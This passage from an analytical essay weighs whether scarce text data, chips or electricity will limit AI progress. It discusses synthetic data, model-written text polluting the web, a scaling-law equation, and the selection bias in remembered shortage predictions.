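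Rewritten text therefore looks more like reserve growth than a backstop. It gets more training data out of human writing, but the gain is a fixed multiple of a fixed stock. Synthetic data comes close to being a backstop only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In history or medicine, a model can rephrase what people have recorded but cannot supply facts that no one has recorded.

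### The web as an open-access resource

Copying the web doesn't use it up, so pollution is a better comparison than overfishing. Shumailov and colleagues warn that model-written text will contaminate the data developers later collect from the web, making records of genuine human activity more valuable. Somebody who fills a website with machine-written articles suffers almost none of this harm, and nobody can charge them for it. The web shares this weakness with other open-access resources, and new public writing on sites such as Stack Overflow is also declining.

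The damage mainly affects text about recent events. Common Crawl, a free public archive, holds over 250 billion pages, many of them older than ChatGPT, and new pollution does not alter those copies. People also still write a great deal. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. The upper figure is about the size of the whole indexed web, but most of the text went to private messages and closed platforms that most developers cannot access.

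### Whether the scarcest input sets the limit

Plentiful chips would make up for scarce text only if computing can replace text. Researchers commonly describe a model's error, L, with an equation that Kang and colleagues also fitted to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. More computing allows a larger N, which shrinks the second term, but the third term stays the same unless D grows. If α and β are equal, a developer who divides its computing optimally between N and D makes the two terms equal. From that point, even an infinitely large model trained on the same text could remove only half of the avoidable error. More computing can therefore make up for some missing text, but each additional amount of missing text takes more computing to replace.

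Computing can also reduce the amount of real text a model needs. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gave a small model 200 million tokens of real text and unlimited computing. Adding synthetic versions of that text let the model match a baseline trained on 1.48 to 1.80 times as much real data. Datasets grow by that factor in only five to eight months.

Chips, memory and electricity can hardly replace one another inside a finished data centre, so the scarcest of them sets the limit, at least for a while. Designers have more freedom to substitute one for another over several years. Huawei, for example, used extra electricity to make up for weaker chips.

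Better algorithms might substitute for data, chips and electricity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more hardware. The usual objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought finds this unconvincing and sees a good chance that progress could accelerate anyway, though it describes the work as a rough research note. If Forethought is right, a chip shortage could arrive as forecast without preventing faster AI progress.

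### How the precedents were chosen

Ferguson and Levin support their case with "generations of" failed peak-oil predictions. Those predictions did fail, but oil is also the most famous example of a failed forecast, and relying on famous failures can exaggerate how often shortage warnings are wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 warnings prove false, and people remember half of the false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. They will remember 35 failures and 3 successes, and conclude that such warnings are wrong 92% of the time instead of 70%.

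People forget some correct warnings because a substitute made the shortage unimportant. Greenland's cryolite mine did run out, but few people outside the aluminium industry had reason to notice. Conservationists have the opposite bias, and retell the collapse of the northern cod more often than the story of a fishery that managers protected in time.

Calculating a base rate would require a complete list of warnings, including obscure ones, with the same test applied to each. The closest thing to such a list is the record of general energy forecasts. The US Energy Information Administration regularly compares its old projections with what happened, but those projections are mostly about prices, output and consumption, and seldom about anything running out. Krautkraemer found that oil forecasters were persistently too pessimistic, which is useful evidence but covers only one commodity.

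Lists drawn up before the outcome was known are a partial remedy. None of the 19 materials in the Club of Rome's table has run out in more than fifty years. By contrast, the Food and Agriculture Organization classes more than a third of marine fish stocks as overfished, and Jacks's 40 commodities became more expensive as a group after 1950. The base rate therefore depends on the type of resource and on whether the warning is of exhaustion or only of higher prices.

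Chips and power equipment arguably don't fit with any of these. Their closest precedents are shortages of manufacturing capacity, such as the processor shortage of 2023, the memory boom of 2018 and the turbine boom of the dot-com years. The processor shortage eased within months and later returned, while the memory and turbine booms ended with too much capacity. Three cases are too few to give a base rate, and these too are the cases people remember.
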